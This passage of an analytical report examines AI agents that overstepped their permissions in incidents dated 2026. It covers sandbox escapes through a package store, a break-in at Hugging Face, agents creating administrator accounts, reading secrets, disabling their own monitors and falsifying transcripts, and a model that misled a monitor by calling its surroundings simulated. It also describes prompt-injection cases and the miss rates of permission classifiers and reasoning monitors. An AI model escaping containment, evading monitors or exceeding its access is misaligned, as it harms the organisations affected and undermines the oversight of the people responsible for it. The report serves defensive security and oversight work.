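| Install packages from the mirror | Yes | Granted | Granted, from an approved list |
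| Propose changes to the login page | No | Granted | Reachable if someone approves a wider role |
| Read the file that holds the deployment token | No | Granted | Not granted, and the company has removed the token |
| Deploy with that token | No | Reachable | Closed, because the company has cancelled the token |
| Widen its own role | No | Reachable if its account can edit roles | Closed by a permission ceiling |
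| Reach production through a flaw in the mirror | No | Reachable | Closed if the mirror has no route to production |
| Reach other systems through the mirror | No | Reachable | Still reachable where the mirror needs a connection |
| Ship harmful code by misleading the reviewer | No | Reachable | Still reachable, but only in the invoice-date code |

Most of the improvement comes from routine maintenance. Removing and cancelling the token removes the agent's easiest route to production, whatever model the agent runs on. The new role also narrows the first gap, since the agent can no longer propose changes to files unrelated to dates.

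The file restriction will sometimes be too narrow, because the fault may lie in a shared library that the role doesn't cover. If the company handles 100 tickets a week and one in five needs an extra file, someone has to judge 20 requests for wider access each week. This could cause approval fatigue, so the company might do better to include the shared library in the role and accept a slightly wider gap.

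Three routes remain at least partly open. The reviewer must still be able to merge code. The mirror must still fetch packages from somewhere, so an agent that takes control of the mirror could reach whatever it contacts to get them. The agent might also find a flaw in the software that enforces the new limits.

The most basic objection to relying on permissions is that a flaw in the enforcing software can let through a request that the agent's role doesn't allow. Cutting the mirror's route to production is a stronger limit, but it still depends on network equipment, which can be misconfigured, as the router was in UK AISI's Zero Energy test.

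### What tests of policy enforcement have measured

Some researchers have built software that checks an agent's tool calls against written rules. Ji and colleagues published one of the more thorough tests of this kind of software, using SEAgent. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, which applies a central set of rules to every program and lets none opt out.

In SEAgent, each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive that action is, and whether its results are private or come from unverified sources. While the agent works on a user's request, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, databases and other agents have passed information to which. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules. The first matching rule determines whether SEAgent blocks the call, asks the user or allows it. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.

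The main rule in the test blocks an agent from writing or executing anything of moderate or high sensitivity after it has taken in unverified outside content. Another rule stops an unverified agent from causing any tool call above low sensitivity, even through a second agent.

The graph addresses the objection that checks on single calls miss harmful sequences. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a web-browsing agent from an unverified source asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. A check on the last call alone would show only a trusted agent using its own tool. SEAgent blocks the request after tracing it back to the browsing agent.

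Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central model makes a plan and separate models run each tool in isolation. The attacks came from AgentDojo, which plants instructions in the results of tools for banking, travel, office work and messaging, and from an extended version of InjecAgent, which also plants them in reference databases that the agent consults. To test the agents' ability to do useful work, they rewrote 214 tasks from the API-Bank benchmark, involving 52 tools, each as a single request.

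| Result | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AgentDojo | 39% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Successful attacks through databases, InjecAgent | 50–80% | 3–55% | 0% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool | 70% | 54% | 75% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79% | 37% | 71% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63% | 37% | 68% |
| Legitimate tasks blocked, two tools | – | 18% | 0% |
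| Legitimate tasks blocked, three or more tools | – | 6% | 5% |

SEAgent's result is impressive, especially compared with IsolateGPT, which stopped most attacks on AgentDojo but made the agent much worse at its tasks. IsolateGPT's results on the database attacks varied widely depending on which model read the planted text. Its central planner was easy to mislead, while the isolated models were mostly safe. In the timing tests, SEAgent took less than a hundredth of a second on average to check the rules.

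The zero is less surprising given that Ji and colleagues wrote the rules for the types of attack in the test. A rule that blocks every sensitive action after the agent reads unverified content will stop nearly any attack that works through such content. It is harder to know how much legitimate work the rule would also block.

SEAgent wrongly blocked only two of the rewritten tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues say that a real deployment could avoid this by labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so the label would also expose the agent to planted instructions again. A coding agent often reads outside documentation before it changes code, so the same rules could block much more of its work than they did in the benchmark.

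A second version of the test kept the original conversations and turned on SEAgent's memory component, which selects what to carry over from earlier exchanges. The share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, which Ji and colleagues call a modest difference, but the drop was large for tasks with two tools, from 74% to 50%. They didn't report how many legitimate tasks the rules blocked in this test, so the results can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the memory component.

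There is less evidence on teams of agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the door attack and its defence as a case study, because they knew of no large benchmark for such attacks. They also ran SEAgent on teams handling travel and mortgage requests, with 30 tasks of each kind, and it met more of the users' goals than the baseline did. But they left out the labels and rule enforcement in those runs, so the figures mainly concern memory and speed.

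SEAgent also depends on correct labels. In the tests, a language model proposed them and people corrected them. The labels don't change while the agent works, which makes decisions predictable, but a tool labeled "trusted" keeps that label even after someone has tampered with it.

Ji and colleagues' assumption that only hostile input makes agents escalate matters most here. Suppose the invoice agent reads the deployment token in its own company's repository and uses it to deploy. No unverified source is involved, so none of the tested rules applies, and SEAgent would allow the call by default. A company could write a rule for that case if it anticipated it. It could also reverse the default and block every call that no rule allows, but this would prevent some useful work. Ji and colleagues tested neither option, so the zero in the table is not evidence of how SEAgent would handle an overeager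 agent when no attacker is involved.

Researchers have also found a way around CaMeL, a defence that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. In one example, a homeowner asks the agent to give a daughter access to the house and says that her ID is in a recent message. A planted line in the message supplies the attacker's ID instead. The agent makes the planned calls in the planned order but gives the attacker access. A defence therefore has to check what goes into each call as well as the order of the calls.

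OpenAI has run one test on agents that overstepped with no attacker involved. It used records from the Hugging Face incident to test the reviewer model from its coding product. This model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI doesn't report how often the reviewer stops legitimate work, so the test doesn't show the trade-off that Ji and colleagues measured.

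### What developers changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's incident shows why blocking an agent's direct connection to the internet can fail. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the attempt as designed, but the agent then went through the package store instead.

OpenAI had already tried to repair the store in early July, when it replaced the store, withdrew the shared credential, blocked the vulnerable functions it knew about, and restricted the kinds of request agents could send. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed, but agents reached the internet through it again less than two days after it came back online.

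The repairs were sensible, and removing the shared credential is standard least-privilege practice. But they closed only particular routes through a service that still had a connection the agents were trying to use. On 20 July, after OpenAI recognised its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it blocked research workloads from using the store and then removed it from their environment. It also initially denied those workloads any outbound connection and required them to run in small virtual machines, which separate code from the host computer more strictly than ordinary containers do.

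OpenAI's longer-term design assumes that any one part may fail. High-risk workloads run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. Technical rules prohibit them from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Other controls stop a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits. These controls address the events of 19 July, when agents created public entry points to OpenAI's infrastructure.

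Layering protections works only if the layers are independent. If an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each of two independent barriers, it has a 1% chance of getting past both. If both barriers rely on the same package store, one flaw in the store may defeat both, and the second barrier adds almost nothing. A company can check for such shared dependencies by asking, for each service its agents can use, which protections would still hold if an agent controlled that service.

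The one exception in OpenAI's design is that high-risk workloads may still use a service that supplies cached internet content for specific workflows. In May, agents used a service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. OpenAI now allows live fetching only for other research workloads, case by case, which should make the exception safer. But the service is still shared and at the edge of the sandbox, as the package store was.

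Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection stays outside the sandbox, where the agent can't read it. The testers verify this setup before every evaluation. The instructions must also state what is in scope and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions that may turn out to be false.

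Anthropic also made broader changes to its own systems. It reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default and retired some shared internal services. Most of this work started in April, before the company knew of the incidents, and it did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Few companies that only use agents could reassign that many.

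Staff at UK AISI must now justify internet access for each cyber test. The institute is adding finer network controls so that agents can reach what a test requires without having access to the rest of the internet. It also accepts that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

UK AISI and Anthropic now want testers to confirm that a task has a legitimate solution before an agent attempts it. A company could similarly check that the invoice agent's new role includes the permissions needed to complete a typical ticket.

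These changes mostly concern evaluations, and ordinary companies can copy the principle more easily than the details. A coding agent usually needs a live repository and current packages, so it couldn't complete most tickets in an environment that connects only to the model. The company has to leave some connections open and carefully check what the agent can reach through each one.

Anthropic also recommends testing the sandbox with the model that will run in it. The model first examines the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is the most direct response to the objection that permissions don't bind an agent that finds a new flaw, because the test can reveal such flaws before deployment. As with any failed capability test, a failed escape doesn't guarantee that later attempts will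 fail.

Configurations also change, and OpenAI notes that gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. It therefore plans to have its own models attack its research environments continuously. OpenAI had started initial assessments when it published its report, but it gave no results.

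## Monitoring for newly acquired access

After the company in the running example narrows its coding agent's permissions, the agent can still reach some systems through the package mirror and can still mislead a reviewer. The company therefore needs to notice when the agent becomes able to do something it couldn't do before. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had no alert for this, while OpenAI had several but did not stop its agents in time.

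### Signs that an agent has gained access

Gaining access usually leaves a record, because the system that accepts a credential or creates an account logs the event. The table lists the main signs of newly acquired access, with examples from the OpenAI and UK AISI incidents.

| Sign | Where it usually appears | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New account | Identity logs | Agents created 22 administrator accounts in OpenAI's package store |
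| New credential | Identity logs | Agents got the store to issue access tokens valid for a year |
| Changed permissions or settings | Control-plane logs | Agents installed plug-ins that let them run commands in the store |
| Unexpected connection | Network logs | Data left UK AISI's systems through Tor, an anonymity network |
| Identity used outside its task | Identity logs | The store's own roles made unusual identity-related requests |
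| Control of the underlying machine | Host sensors | Agents took over the machine beneath the store |

Identity logs record who logged in and with which credential, and who created accounts or changed roles. Network logs record which machines contacted each other. Control-plane logs record changes to the infrastructure, such as a new server or firewall rule. Host sensors are programs that monitor the machine they run on for suspicious activity, such as a process gaining administrator rights. OpenAI is introducing a common baseline of identity, network and control-plane monitoring across its research environments, and is adding host sensors.

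An identity used outside its task is probably the hardest sign to recognise. If the coding agent deploys with the forgotten token, production's log shows a valid token deploying code, as it does at every release. To spot the misuse, someone must know that only the release system should use that token and notice that the request came from somewhere else. Shared credentials make this even harder. For example, the shared credential for OpenAI's package store could not show which agent had made a request.

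An agent can overstep using access it already has, which leaves no sign of new access. OpenAI's agents ran their second message board with the permissions for installing packages. Similarly, if a reviewer merges bad code because an agent vouched for it, the log shows an ordinary merge. Unusual volume may still reveal an agent that oversteps, and OpenAI's new network controls include alerts for it, but a single misleading pull request doesn't create unusual volume.

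### Tripwires, action classifiers and reasoning monitors

A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake credential, that no legitimate task needs. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research environment. If the company in the running example left a fake deployment token in the repository, the agent could read the file containing it for innocent reasons, but an attempt to deploy with the token would be hard to justify. The decoy would not detect an agent that found a real token first.

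The action classifier in Claude Code has more than twenty default block rules, according to Anthropic. Several directly concern acquired access, such as the rules against searching credential stores for usable tokens, changing the agent's own permission settings and disabling logs. The classifier also checks the handoff when one agent delegates work to another. To the second agent, the first agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so a task that no person authorized would appear authorized.

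OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. OpenAI's developer page *Auto-review* lists probing for credentials and lasting weakening of security among the things the reviewer looks for. The reviewer examines only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical snapshot in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions ran inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The paper acknowledges that an agent could misbehave inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

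A reasoning monitor checks an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI's monitor looks for deception, cheating, attempts to get around safeguards and similar conduct, and the company aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work. It had much less coverage of research workloads, where the incident happened.

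Anthropic's engineers argue that action classifiers and reasoning monitors complement each other. An action classifier can catch a proposed action that breaks a rule even when the model hides its intentions, and a reasoning monitor may detect those intentions when the model's actions look harmless. The engineers withhold the agent's prose from the Claude Code classifier so that the agent's arguments can't influence its decisions.

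A model's reasoning can also become less reliable as evidence if training rewards or penalises what the model writes there, because the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but discovered in 2026 that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

A related weakness is that agents can sometimes falsify records in their own transcripts, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Even so, a company is safer if some of its evidence comes from network equipment and host machines that the agent doesn't control.

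Agents can also acquire control over the monitoring itself. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI's timeline records no use of those credentials.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives more detail on the two cases from October in which agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring off.

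The chat instruction may explain the first case, if the alerts arrived through that app. Whatever the cause, a disabled monitor looks the same as one with nothing to report. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls still work, which should help tell the two apart.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble about eight weeks before the company stopped the evaluations.

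| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many connection points to see which ones respond | Traced it to an evaluation; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
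| 5 July | An alert after the package store crashed, then evidence that someone had gained administrator access | Took the store offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt the store; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion, published the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Stopped the evaluations, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

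The alert of 27 June worked, and the responders correctly established that agents in the evaluation were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. But they misjudged what this meant. An evaluation that tells agents to hack will produce some suspicious traffic, so the responders may have thought the evaluation explained the alert. The traffic could still be harmful even though an evaluation had caused it.

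On 5 July, OpenAI recognised a serious compromise and fixed the flaw behind it. But the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication and treated the event as a break-in at one service.

OpenAI reports no alert at all between 8 and 13 July, when its agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The network controls refused one agent's attempt to connect on 9 July. If they recorded the refusal, evidently no one acted on the record.

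Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came after the alert at 12:03 UTC. Responders did not begin stopping the evaluations until 17:37. In between, agents stole tokens and read the 956 secrets (14:43), took over the machine running the store (15:59) and created another administrator account (16:48).

UK AISI's agents began out-of-scope activity on 25 July, but the institute's general security monitoring did not raise an alert until the morning of 28 July, when it detected data leaving through Tor. An agent had used Tor to get around network restrictions on a code-hosting site. The evaluation team began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert the institute had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines.

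The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. The agents had permission to use the internet, so opening an account or writing to a stranger would not have stood out as a forbidden connection. Without the use of Tor, the activity might have continued longer.

Anthropic has not reported that its incidents triggered any alert. Staff found them only by searching old transcripts, and did not find the January incident until August. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling easily misses rare events. If reviewers had read a random 1% of all transcripts, they would have had about a 7% chance of seeing any of the seven offending runs.

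People can dismiss a correct warning even when they have time to examine it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had mistaken some of its automated warnings about flawed training environments for false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. The reviewers were judging training tasks, not intrusions, but their error resembles OpenAI's on 27 June.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so anyone who looked at its edit history would have seen the change. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The episode is a clear example of late disclosure, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's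 own monitoring had missed the posts.

### Error rates of automated review

An action classifier can make two kinds of error. It misses when it allows an out-of-scope action, and it raises a false alarm when it blocks a legitimate one.

The classifier in Claude Code works in two stages to balance these errors. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the calls the first has flagged. In Anthropic's original tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

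The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) does not clearly authorize an agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

Independent researchers found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what each agent's permission checker allowed. The third agent was Alibaba's Qwen Code.

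| Checker | Tester and test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic: real overeager actions and ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Anthropic: invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | Anthropic: dangerous commands from its study of paid testers | 11% | – |
| Codex | Trębacz and colleagues: invented overeager actions; requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
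| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues: scope unstated | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues: scope unstated | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues: scope unstated | 80% | 31% |
| Claude Code | Yang and colleagues: scope stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | Yang and colleagues: scope stated | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | Yang and colleagues: scope stated | 20% | 2% |

The developers' tests mostly contain actions that look dangerous, such as sending data outside the company, while the actions in the outside test often look routine. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's files. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention this limit.

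Of the 143 out-of-scope actions in the study, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. People often leave limits unstated, so the high rates give an idea of what a company would experience if it relied on a checker to guess them, though it seems unfair to blame the checker for not enforcing rules it could not know. The smallest group, for Claude Code, contained only 24 out-of-scope actions, so its 54% is approximate.

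Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component were in scope, and submitted the same actions again. Misses and false alarms both fell sharply. Using a stronger checking model did not have this effect. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions with the stronger model. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts and the product treats a refusal as a block.

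Stating the scope also changed the agents' behaviour. In 384 new runs of the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Conditions were close to ideal because the added sentences came from the same answer key that defined the errors, whereas a real company would have to know its limits and write them down correctly. Still, the experiment suggests that a written scope improves automated review more than a better model does.

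### How the errors scale

Even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm a monitoring team, because legitimate actions vastly outnumber illegitimate ones. Suppose one in 10,000 calls that reach a classifier is out of scope, and the classifier has Anthropic's original error rates of 17% and 0.4%.

| Calls reviewed per day | Out of scope | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 |
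| 100,000 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 |

At 100,000 calls a day, only about 2% of the alarms concern a real problem. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would take about 68 hours a day, which is enough work for more than eight full-time staff. Reviewers would also soon learn that nearly all alarms are false, and might dismiss a real one.

The same false alarms are much less disruptive if software handles them. In Claude Code, a blocked agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to proceed, so 400 false alarms lead to 400 retries spread over many users. An agent that made 1,800 reviewed calls would be wrongly blocked about seven times.

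Retries also give an overeager agent more chances to get an out-of-scope action approved. Claude Code stops the agent and prompts the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, an agent that tried three times would succeed about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since a classifier that has blocked an action tends to block similar ones.

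### Replaying incidents through newer monitors

After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the transcripts through their current monitors. OpenAI says its reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

That would have been a useful warning, but OpenAI's staff already knew on 5 July, more than five days before the breach, that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. The responders on 27 June had two weeks to act before the breach. Another alert would have helped only if the people who received it had reacted differently.

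Anthropic tested several monitors on its first three incidents. The live blocking monitors it built after July caught the behaviour "reliably", though it published no detection rates. Its cyber classifiers would have ended every session almost immediately because the prompts described a hacking exercise, but testers switch these classifiers off for such exercises.

The results for the other two monitors were more mixed.

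| Incident | Actions that Claude Code's classifier would have blocked | Offline reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Missed; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Caught; flagged about 50% during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Caught, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

Anthropic counts the classifier as successful in two of the three cases. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was blocked again. The low figure for the research model may be due to the classifier's instructions to allow the intended activity of a hacking exercise.

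Even a 7% detection rate would have been enough to expose the research model if one flag could end a run, because a long attack contains many actions. But in Claude Code, a block stops only one action, and the agent carries on. The protection a monitor offers therefore depends on what happens after a flag as well as on its detection rate.

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the flag rate rose from about 1% to about 50%. In the research model's case, however, only the model's reasoning gave the monitor grounds for a flag. A company that relied on only one kind of evidence would have missed one of the two attacks.

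These replays are limited evidence that the blocking monitors work. Anthropic designed the monitors after learning how the incidents unfolded, so the same incidents are an easy test. A replayed agent also can't respond to the monitor. In the reruns, Mythos 5 did try to work around blocks, and Anthropic says it did too little testing to know how often the model would have succeeded.

The companies have published little about the false alarms these newer monitors would raise in the same kind of workload. A monitor that paged someone about every evaluation would also have caught the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's claim would be much easier to assess if OpenAI had said how many other times its monitor would have paged someone that week.

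Both companies also tested their own products, and both benefit from finding that the problem is now under control. Wijk and colleagues could not check OpenAI's claim because their investigation excluded OpenAI's detection and planned fixes. Anthropic's account is more credible because the company disclosed that one of its monitors would have failed, but someone outside the company would still need to repeat the tests.

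A better design keeps some cases hidden from the developer. Apollo Research attacked Claude Code's classifier with invented misconduct, and Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve it. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks are more malicious than anything the model would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary work.

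A good replay result also applies only to the monitored workloads. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, trained for long-running tasks, whose unwanted actions led the company to pause access. OpenAI then added monitoring of whole runs rather than single actions. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that the new system caught significantly more of the model's past misconduct, that the remaining misses were of low severity, and that OpenAI had seen no major safeguard failures since it restored access. OpenAI published its post, which concerned internal use of one model, on 20 July. The same day, it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, which had come out of evaluation runs.

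### Blocking, later review and response rules

A monitor that blocks actions has to decide before they run, often from a single call and in very little time. Later review can cover the whole run, including steps that look harmless one at a time, but it can't undo anything. A reviewer who read the transcript of the PocketOS deletion an hour later could only have explained the loss. Later review works better for slow or reversible problems, such as an agent that has started to collect credentials it has not yet used.

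One drawback of blocking is that it shows the agent where the limit is. Claude Code instructs a blocked agent to look for a safer approach and not to route around the limit. Codex gives similar instructions, which OpenAI describes as requiring the agent to find "a materially safer path" or stop and ask the user. Anthropic's new monitor for high-risk evaluations is stricter. If it detects an agent aggressively probing its sandbox or unexpectedly reaching the internet, it blocks the call, ends the task and alerts a person.

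Ending the task makes sense in an evaluation, where a false alarm wastes one run, but it would be harder to accept in a product that people use for hours of work at a time. Anthropic uses a modified version of the monitor during training, because a model that lost reward whenever the monitor caught it might learn to avoid the monitor.

OpenAI's new rules address the delay and the misjudgement in its own case. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its reasoning monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

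The second rule requires responders to justify letting an evaluation continue. No such rule existed on 27 June, and the evaluation continued because nobody had found a sufficient reason to stop it, even though responders had just learned that agents were using the package store as a route into the network.

The alert on 19 July came from a security tool rather than the reasoning monitor. If OpenAI had applied the same limits to that alert, it would have paused the evaluation by about 13:03, before the agents stole the tokens at 14:43.

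A rule like this is practical only if false alarms are fairly rare, because each one can halt legitimate work. It also needs someone with the authority to stop an experiment and a quick way to do it. OpenAI is defining who may stop an experiment and building tools that can halt every evaluation of a given type at once. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page.
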